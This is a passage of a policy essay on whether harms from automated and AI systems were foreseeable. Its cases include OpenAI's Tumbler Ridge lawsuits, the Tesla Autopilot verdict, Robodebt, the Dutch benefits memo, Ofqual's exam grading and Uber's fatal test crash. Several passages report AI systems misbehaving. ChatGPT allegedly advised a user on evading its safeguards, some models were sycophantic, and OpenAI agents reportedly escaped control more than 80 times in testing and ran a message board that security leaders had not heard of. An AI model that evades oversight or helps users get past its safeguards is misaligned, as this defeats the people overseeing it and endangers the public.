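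That decision may have been reasonable. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack, and its software flags 90 per cent of those 50 and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It will flag 45 people planning attacks and about 50,000 who are not, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users is planning an attack. Human reviewers should improve on this considerably, and an account that a dozen people debate is presumably more worrying than most. How worrying it looked in June 2025 depends on how many other accounts prompted a similar debate and what those users went on to do. OpenAI has not published that comparison.

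The plaintiffs describe the decision differently. In complaints filed in April 2026, they allege that the safety team urged OpenAI's management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose not to (Michigan Public, 2026). If so, the leaders knew of the warning and overruled it. Plaintiffs in later lawsuits allege that executives put the company's image ahead of safety. Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, denies this in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), calling it "absolutely false" that his colleague Chris Lehane was involved in the original decision and rejecting the idea that public relations played any part. Messages from June 2025 could probably settle who took part and what they recommended.

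Altman apologised to the town in April 2026 and wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. The apology does not show that the staff were careless, because people can regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it. OpenAI also lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police, and now promises to report credible threats even if the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The Logic quotes the company as saying that it would refer the banned account to police under the new rules. But OpenAI wrote those rules after the shooting, and a lower threshold will also lead it to report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. The law professor Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that AI companies should be more open about how they handle such cases instead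 of reporting more users.

In court, OpenAI relies heavily on the argument that it had no duty. It filed a motion to dismiss in the autumn, and an unredacted version became public on 7 December 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The law otherwise rarely requires anyone to protect strangers from a third person.

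OpenAI differs from a therapist in important ways, since its staff did not treat Van Rootselaar and have said that they saw no imminent plan. But it had set up a process for deciding which users to report to the police, so the plaintiffs can argue that it took on some responsibility for using that process carefully. A ruling for either side may show little about whether the shooting surprised OpenAI, because the company could in principle have no duty to warn even if all dozen employees had predicted it.

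Even if OpenAI had no duty to warn, the allegation that ChatGPT itself helped her would remain. *Mother Jones* reported that the chatbot advised her on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90 per cent after she wrote that she did not like the newer version and would use another AI model. These figures may help OpenAI dispute causation. But 1,800 refusals is unusual for one user, so the figures also raise the question of whether anyone was counting them before the shooting.

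### A verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. While he was bending down to look for his dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

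Tesla could hardly have claimed that it did not foresee inattentive drivers. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver had to watch the road, and Tesla had built in alerts for drivers who took their hands off the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board had also formally warned Tesla in September 2017. After investigating a fatal Autopilot crash elsewhere in Florida, it recommended that Tesla and other carmakers do more to detect whether drivers were paying attention, and restrict such systems to the kinds of road they were designed for. In 2020 the board's chairman complained that Tesla was the only one of those carmakers that had not formally responded.

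These recommendations named both the danger and the precautions 19 months before the crash. Better monitoring of drivers could help whatever the distraction was, even though nobody could have predicted the dropped phone.

Tesla instead denied that the car was defective and blamed the driver. This was a serious argument because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

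Jurors do not have to explain which evidence persuaded them, so nobody can tell how much the 2017 recommendations mattered. The jury also heard about Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Such claims are relevant to foreseeability because a company that exaggerates what its system can do should expect drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla objected that using this evidence was unfair, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected the objection when she upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

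Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million if the court used the $42.6 million figure. A complete reversal would not necessarily mean that the crash was unforeseeable, since the court could rule for Tesla on other grounds.

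### What the states allege

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI a month before supporting Tesla. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight used the same outside lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The complaints should therefore count as roughly one set of allegations rather than eight separate investigations.

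The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. They say whistleblowers and other insiders have indicated that the company should know about the dangers, and they cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users. To win on the main charge, a state generally has to show that OpenAI misled consumers, so it may not need to prove that anyone predicted a particular injury. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief", a standard legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

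California sued OpenAI on 16 November and disputed its claim that the Hugging Face break-in was a surprise. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also notes that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it hard for OpenAI to call the general danger unforeseeable, but they do not show that it expected its own test to cause such an attack.

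The state further alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Only ignoring them would mean that OpenAI knew about the signs, and the state apparently does not yet have enough evidence to choose between the two, or does not need to. The state also writes that, according to OpenAI, the company learned it had lost control after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in OpenAI's own timeline, the company made the connection only after a later internal alert.

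The most important new fact in the complaint, if accurate, is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Congressman Casar had asked for such a figure in September. But the total alone does not establish what OpenAI knew in early July. If staff had recorded 60 of those incidents by then, the company had plenty of warning. If it found most of them later by searching old logs, they mainly show that its monitoring was poor. The number of test runs matters too, because 80 incidents in 1,000 runs would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying it had improved safety since the summer.

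### What discovery can add

In discovery, the opposing side can ask for information that a company left out of its own report. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are seeking OpenAI's internal documents about the decision not to alert the police, according to CFJC Today. These could show who wanted to call the police and why, what managers read before they decided, and how the account compared with others that staff reviewed that year. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also question employees under oath about anything the documents leave unclear. Neither OpenAI's letter to the Canadian minister nor Altman's apology provides this information.

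Discovery can also uncover records that a company says it does not have. In the Tesla case, the company told the plaintiffs it could not find important data about the crash, the *Washington Post* reported in August 2025. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car, and Tesla then acknowledged that a copy had been on its servers. Its lawyer said the company had not realised it had the data, which suggests that an institution can lose track of what it knows even during a lawsuit over a death.

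But if the court accepts OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn, it could dismiss those claims before OpenAI has to hand over its internal messages. OpenAI has also asked the court to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to Canada, arguing that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, where a California court can't compel witnesses (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). That is a fair point about the police, the school and the people who treated Van Rootselaar, but the evidence about what OpenAI foresaw is more likely to be at its headquarters in San Francisco.

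Even documents that plaintiffs obtain may stay secret. OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, citing the police investigation, a US law on electronic communications and Canadian privacy law. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all of these reasons on 3 December, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly for guidance on making weapons, and will decide later how to handle the complete logs. The conversations will show what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar, but not what OpenAI's staff thought when they read her messages.

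Governments can demand documents before they sue, but they don't always get them. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, the state had received almost nothing that employees wrote to each other, where a prior warning would most likely be.

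Most civil cases settle, and a settlement can keep the evidence private permanently. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the Key Largo trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. If Tesla had accepted, it would have paid about $183 million less than the present judgment, and a jury would never have heard what the company knew about inattentive drivers.

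## What public inquiries and studies of organisations found

Nobody can settle a public inquiry to keep the evidence private, as a company can with a lawsuit. Many inquiries can also demand documents and question witnesses. Australia gave these powers to its Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated an automated system for recovering welfare overpayments. It issued 180 notices demanding documents, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Like jurors, the people who run inquiries know how events turned out, but they can also read what officials wrote before anyone knew the outcome.

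Most of the systems in the cases below were simple automation. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and England's exam regulator used a statistical formula. The Dutch officials who stopped families' childcare benefits acted largely on their own suspicions, although the tax office also used a self-learning model to choose which claims to check. Only Uber's test car depended on machine learning. The simpler systems are relevant to AI because nobody can blame their failures on opacity. If officials went ahead despite warnings about a one-line calculation, making AI systems easier to understand will not be enough to get people to act on warnings.

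### Robodebt

Australian law generally requires officials to calculate a welfare payment from what the person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits, and the government would demand money back unless they could prove otherwise.

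The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. Most of the dates below come from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes the events of March 2019.

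| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2014 | A Social Services policy official advised that averaging did not follow the law and that nobody could defend such debts in court | A manager told colleagues that they would take the idea "off the table" |
| 18 December 2014 | A Social Services lawyer advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Nobody told Human Services before Christmas |
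| 12 February 2015 | A Human Services brief to the social services minister acknowledged that the plan needed a change in the law | The minister approved further work, and the proposal that reached a cabinet committee in March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful | Social Services never asked for a final version |
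| March 2019 | A government solicitor advised that the scheme was probably unlawful | Human Services dropped a debt that a court was about to examine, and kept the scheme going |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging broke the law | The government stopped relying on it soon afterwards |

The November 2014 advice was an unusually good warning. It identified the fault, the rule that fault broke and the likely result in court more than six months before the scheme began. The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

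In 2014 the warning seems not to have reached Human Services. Two Social Services officials testified that they had found the plan laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear, but they gave Human Services no sign of this. LSJ, an Australian magazine for lawyers, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Human Services heard about the November advice at the time. An internal Human Services note from October 2014 had also concluded that the law allowed averaging, so some staff may have sincerely believed that it did. But sincere belief does not explain the actions of anyone who read the February 2015 brief.

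In early 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was examining the scheme. Social Services told the Ombudsman that the 2014 legal advice had concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission found this untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to, partly by leaving the 2014 advice out of the department's first reply. It also found that Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the cabinet proposal.

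The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people, who included Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. The Royal Commission had made adverse findings about all six. The findings differ partly because conduct can be wrong without being legally corrupt. But the difference also shows how hard it is to prove what somebody knew or intended, even for an investigator who has the emails and can question the people who wrote them.

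### The Dutch benefits memo

From 2006 the Dutch tax office routinely stopped a family's childcare benefit as soon as it suspected something was wrong, then asked the parents for information. Many parents could not use childcare while they waited, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), a briefing for the lower house of the Dutch parliament. On 7 March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the tax office had broken the law on benefits.

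Six days later Sandra Palmen, whose job was to check that the tax office's benefits branch followed the law, wrote a memo about a group of parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. According to the tax publisher Nextens, she described objections that officials had left unanswered for more than two years and benefits they had stopped on the wrong legal grounds. She advised the tax office to compensate the parents, but it did not, as the chair of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer recalled.

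Palmen wrote her memo after these parents had lost their benefits, so it counts as a prior warning only of the harm that followed, more years of debt and litigation for families the state could have compensated in 2017. That harm was still serious, and the court's ruling made it hard to dismiss her advice as one employee's opinion.

Parliament received part of the memo on 20 October 2020 and all of it on 4 December, according to *Aanbieding onderzoek PwC* (2021), a government letter. By then a parliamentary committee with the power to demand documents was investigating the scandal. The opposition MP Renske Leijten told the Tweede Kamer that the committee did not have the memo at first, and that it emerged only after persistent questions from another MP, Pieter Omtzigt. She accused the government of an almost successful cover-up. The power to demand documents is of limited use if an inquiry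 does not know that a document exists and the institution does not produce it.

The prime minister promised an independent investigation, and the finance ministry hired the accounting firm PwC to find out who had received the memo. Drawing on PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), the government explained that the memo had not reached the top. According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, a working group had dealt with the case, and the branch's management team had apparently heard about the group's work at most once. PwC found no sign that anyone had otherwise reported the group's meetings to senior officials or ministers.

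This supports the view that the warning was lost in 2017. That view is less convincing for the period after June 2019, because the Ministerie van Financiën (the finance ministry) acknowledged that its staff increasingly understood the scale of the problems during that period. PwC's work did not support press reports that the responsible junior minister had discussed the memo in June 2019. But people who know about a problem can withhold information about it from parliament without having seen the best document on it.

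The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. "Unprecedented" was a fair description of the scale of the harm, but Palmen had reported the injustice almost four years before the committee did.

### The "mutant algorithm"

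When the British government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had to produce grades without them. Teachers ranked their pupils in each subject. Except in small classes, Ofqual then gave each school roughly the spread of grades that its earlier pupils had earned, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in previous exams.

Some of these grades were bound to be wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of a school's maths pupils usually earn the top grade, so the formula gives that grade to one pupil in a class of 20. If each pupil independently has a 5 per cent chance of deserving it, the chance that two or more deserve it is 1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 26 per cent. The formula would therefore mark down at least one pupil who deserved the top grade in roughly a quarter of such classes. Anyone who understood the formula could have predicted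 that this would happen to some pupils, though nobody could have known which ones.

Several people raised concerns about Ofqual's 2020 grading method before the results came out. In April 2020 the Royal Statistical Society offered Ofqual two independent experts to help check the method, but the experts declined to take part when Ofqual asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. In early July Jon Coles, a former senior official at the Department for Education, wrote to the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, about his concerns. According to the education magazine Tes, Coles told the public inquiry into the pandemic that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people, and that Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this. Memories of a conversation five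 years earlier are weak evidence on either side, but the press reported the letter in August 2020.

Ofqual released the grades on 13 August, and almost 40 per cent were lower than teachers had predicted. Four days later it withdrew them and used the teachers' grades instead. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their results. The government had already tried to explain the events in a Cabinet Office paper dated two days earlier, *Exam results 2020* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), which was subtitled "what happened".

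The formula had done what its designers told it to do, although "mutant" suggests that it had changed by itself. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual at the time, later said that the regulator knew "in many cases people would be given the wrong grade", as Booth reported in Schools Week. He blamed a gross miscalculation about what was an acceptable way to treat people. He had earlier told MPs that it was a "fundamental mistake" to think the public would ever accept the algorithm, according to FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco*. By his account, Ofqual foresaw the wrong grades but misjudged how people would react to them.

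The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, reviewed the grading in all four parts of the UK. FE Week reports that it found the teams had "worked with integrity" in the time available, though different choices might have led to different results in places. None of the four models won public confidence. These findings are a partial defence of the statisticians, who had to replace a national exam in a few months. They do not support Johnson's explanation, because they account for the whole failure without a mutation.

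### An email five days before a death

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed.

Gizmodo reported that on 13 March Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had emailed Eric Meyhofer, who headed its self-driving programme, along with the vice president for software and five other executives and lawyers. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his warning that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He also criticised the backup drivers' behaviour, some of whom seemed badly trained or vetted, and wanted Uber to put a second person back in each car (Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before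 fatal accident*, 2018).

Uber did not claim that the crash was unforeseeable. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote of "incredibly sad news" and said the company was helping the police to understand what had happened (Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). Tempe's police chief came closer to claiming surprise when she told the *San Francisco Chronicle* soon after the crash that it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or the software was driving.

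The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had also warned Tesla about inattentive drivers, contradicts this in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for nearly a third of the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

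The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it reclassified her it discarded its record of where she had been. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and left the operator to act. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two systems interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking on. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

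Uber had foreseen this kind of accident. It trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. The software did not reflect what Uber's trainers knew, which suggests that a failure to pass warnings between teams was more to blame than a lack of foresight.

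The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's own actions and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars in the autumn of 2017 so that it could run more of them. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, or told Vasquez to put the phone away. Miller hadn't predicted this particular crash, but the precaution he asked for could have prevented it. Uber could probably have acted on his email within five days, since it stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg died.

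### How danger comes to look normal

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan offered an explanation of why people can see a warning and still not act on it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986, although engineers had warned the night before that the cold might affect the rubber seals in its booster rockets. A seal failed and seven astronauts died. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, and each time engineers and managers had studied the damage, judged it acceptable and approved the next launch. Vaughan concluded that they had gradually come to accept a departure from the original design as normal, rather than knowingly gambling with lives. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

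The mistake is easy to make because safe outcomes feel like stronger evidence than they are. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If every mission had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe missions in a row would still happen about 38 per cent of the time (0.96²⁴).

Vaughan's theory predicts that after an accident, investigators will find a series of recorded warning signs that people explained away in good faith. Those people would be sincerely surprised by the accident, even though the harm was foreseeable. Uber's case fits this quite well. If a car was damaged nearly every other day and nobody died, managers could easily come to regard damage as part of testing. But Uber did not treat all misconduct as normal. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in about ten months and dismissed nine of them. Its failure was seldom checking the camera recordings, even though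 its few checks kept finding offenders.

Robodebt contradicts the theory, because Social Services staff recognised within weeks that averaging was probably unlawful, rather than slowly getting used to it, and the later findings about Wilson and Withnell concern deliberate deception. The Dutch memo supports another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", meaning that dividing work between units hides information from the people who decide, even if nobody intends this. The same idea could explain why OpenAI's security leaders had not heard about the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

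### Keeping knowledge unofficial

In *The Unknowers* (2019) and earlier articles, Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, argues that ignorance is a resource institutions can use to avoid liability and to claim afterwards that nobody knew. Laboratory games about strategic ignorance involve one person who can avoid information by not clicking a button, whereas McGoey studies how organisations arrange not to know. This may require some of their members to know quite well which questions to avoid.

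Her theory predicts that institutions will often stop just before a suspicion becomes an official fact. For example, anyone who read the draft legal advice of 2018 knew what the lawyers thought, but as long as it remained a draft, Social Services could maintain that it had no settled advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme evidently saw the danger, because it recommended that a department that leaves legal advice in draft should have to record its reasons within three months.

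Another Robodebt episode shows how hard McGoey's theory is to prove. The Royal Commission found that in 2017 Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, told PwC not to deliver its nearly finished written report on the scheme. The department still paid for it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later asked PwC for any record of such an instruction. None of the eight documents PwC produced contained one, and the anti-corruption commission found that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct. McGoey would expect a missing record if officials wanted to stay ignorant, but the record would also be missing if nobody gave the instruction. Her theory is more useful when some other trace survives, such as an unfinished draft or an unopened recording.

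Two cases count against her view, because neither organisation started out avoiding knowledge. Social Services asked for legal advice in 2014, and the Dutch tax office employed Palmen to tell it when it was breaking the law. Avoidance made more sense later, when an honest answer would have exposed years of past debts as well as stopping new ones. Ben-Shahar's argument about products already in use implies the same pattern.

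### Who gets the blame

Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, studied how officials try to avoid blame. His book *The Blame Game* (2011) starts from the observation that voters notice failures more than successes. It describes three groups of strategies. Officials can change how people see an event, by making excuses or giving a different account of it. They can arrange in advance for somebody else to be responsible, such as an agency at arm's length from ministers. Or they can choose procedures that leave little room for judgement, so that they can say they were only following the rules if something goes wrong.

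The exam grades involved all three. A formula replaced individual judgement, an independent regulator ran it, and the prime minister blamed the algorithm. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned in August 2020 and the education department's most senior official had to leave soon afterwards, while Williamson stayed in office for another year. The strategy only partly worked, because the government had to abandon the grades within four days and opposition politicians kept blaming Williamson. Hood's theory is better at explaining why officials claim to be surprised than at predicting whether anyone will believe them.

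It also does not show whether the claim is false. An official who was truly surprised wants to avoid blame as much as one who was not, so a motive to say "nobody could have known" is weak evidence that somebody did.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it hard to hold anyone responsible for harm from computers. So many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible for the whole. Engineers and the public treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. And the companies that own software claim the rights to it while disclaiming liability for what it does. By her account, these barriers will obscure responsibility even if nobody lies.

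"Mutant algorithm" is almost a textbook case of blaming the computer, and it may have done harm beyond the unfairness. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would now avoid useful statistical models for fear of a similar backlash. Robodebt is a better test of the first barrier, because many people in two departments worked on the scheme. Investigators with legal powers could still establish who wrote each warning and who received it. The number of contributors therefore made responsibility hard to trace, but not impossible. Nissenbaum's theory is right about how much work this took. The anti-corruption commission reported more than 11 years after the first advice, and nobody faced prosecution as a result of its findings.

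Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, predicts that people will blame the human operator of an automated system for failures over which the operator had limited control. In a 2019 article, she called this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its maker, much as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

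The aftermath of the Uber crash largely followed this pattern. In 2019 prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Visual Expert, a site about human factors in accidents, criticises the NTSB for naming her inattention as the probable cause after accepting that people are very poor at monitoring automation. That is a fair criticism of the stated cause, which is what most readers will remember, but the report gives far more attention to Uber's decisions than to hers. Vasquez could have put her phone away, but she had no control over the missing second operator, the disabled brakes or the software that wasn't designed to account for pedestrians.

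Elish's theory does not fit the other three cases, where no single operator stood between the system and the person harmed. In England, the blame fell on the computer. In Australia and the Netherlands, much of the burden fell on the people harmed, who had to prove that they owed nothing. An agent that works without supervision also has no operator to blame. Its developer or deployer would need another explanation for a failure, and "nobody could have predicted it" is an obvious choice.

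### Regulators with something to defend

Suppose a regulator approves the hospital's scheduling agent in January, and the heart patient dies in June. If the fault was foreseeable, people will ask why the regulator did not test for it or require the developer to. The regulator may also have to reopen its approvals of similar agents for other hospitals. If the fault was unforeseeable, both the developer and the regulator did their jobs. The regulator therefore shares the developer's interest in a finding that the fault was unforeseeable, although it earns nothing from the product.

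That interest disappears if the regulator can show that the developer deceived it. Saying "they hid it from us" protects the regulator better than saying "nobody could have known", because it explains the mistake and puts the blame on the developer.

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Robodebt scheme was operating consistently with the law. Human Services officials had contributed to the report, including its recommendations, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). One of them boasted in a job application that he had "shaped" it, though he told the Royal Commission that the practice was quite normal. The minister then cited the report against critics. A later finding that the scheme had been plainly unlawful all along would therefore embarrass the Ombudsman too. The Ombudsman could later point to evidence that officials had misled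 it, which was a better defence than claiming surprise. That defence was only partial, because critics had publicly questioned the scheme's legality before the investigation began.

Ofqual had an even stronger interest, since it had designed the system it would normally have been expected to judge. Taylor's admission that Ofqual knew many grades would be wrong is more credible because it went against the interests of the body he had led.

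Arizona, by contrast, had no decision of its own to defend, because it had invited self-driving cars with almost no conditions and had never approved Uber's. Eight days after the crash, the governor suspended Uber's testing and described the death as an unquestionable failure to put public safety first. Blaming the company also drew attention away from the state's own rules. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* counted limited public oversight among the failures the investigators exposed.

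The NTSB neither approves nor regulates vehicles, so it was free to criticise all of them. It faulted the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for making developers' safety reports voluntary and not evaluating those it received. By the end of 2019, only 16 manufacturers and developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. Arizona required even less from companies that kept a person in the car. Uber had submitted no application or safety statement to the state before Herzberg died, so Arizona had no document from the company setting out what might go wrong.

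## Laws and company practices that put warnings on record

Arizona could have obtained such a document by requiring one. The European Union and some US states now require AI developers to write down certain dangers in advance and to report certain incidents afterward. A record made before a harm can show that the developer foresaw it, while an incident report can show only what happened and when the developer noticed. However, a report of one harm may serve as a warning of the next.

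The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers of those models can comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the duties in these state laws apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million.

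| Record | Made before or after a harm? | Who can read it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk file for a high-risk system (AI Act) | Before | Regulators, on request | From the system's launch, once the duty applies |
| Safety framework and model report (EU code) | Before | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Around the model's release |
| Safety framework (state laws) | Before | Anyone, apart from redactions | On publication |
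| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use (California) | Before | The state's emergency office | Usually every three months |
| System card | Before | Anyone | Usually on release day |
| Warning letter from attorneys general | Before the next harm | Usually anyone | At once |
| Incident report (EU code) | After | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| Incident report (California) | After | The state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
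| Incident report (New York, from 2027) | After | The state | 72 hours |
| OpenAI's page of misalignment reports | After | Anyone | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

### Dangers that developers must write down

The risk file for high-risk systems is the fullest of these records. The developer must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", including those from foreseeable misuse, act on them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital's scheduling agent might count as high-risk, because the Act lists triage of emergency patients, though lawyers could argue about whether an operating list is triage. If it does count, its file might record that the agent could misrank urgent patients and that the developer accepted this risk because a nurse reads the list. After a death, an investigator could tell from the file whether the developer had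 missed the danger or accepted it.

The developer must keep the file for ten years and keep it up to date. But the Act does not expressly require the developer to preserve every earlier version in a form that nobody can alter, so the file may not show whether a line about transferred patients was written before the launch or in the week after the death. The duty has also not started yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed it from August of that year to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

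The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Under the EU's code of practice, developers describe scenarios in which a model could do large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or loss of human control. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. Somebody can later compare this forecast with events.

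Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said that model capabilities "have grown faster than we expected" (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could check this claim against the estimates OpenAI gave it. The public can't, because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

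California's frameworks are public, but they cover only catastrophic risks, roughly those where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The heart patient's death and the Tumbler Ridge shooting are both far below that threshold. A framework also focuses more on how a company will look for risks than on what it expects to find. The summaries of risks from internal use might be more specific, but California exempts them from public records requests.

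Developers are often franker about ordinary harms in system cards, as OpenAI was about emotional dependence in its card for GPT-4o. But they publish these cards when they release a model, so a model kept inside the company may never have one.

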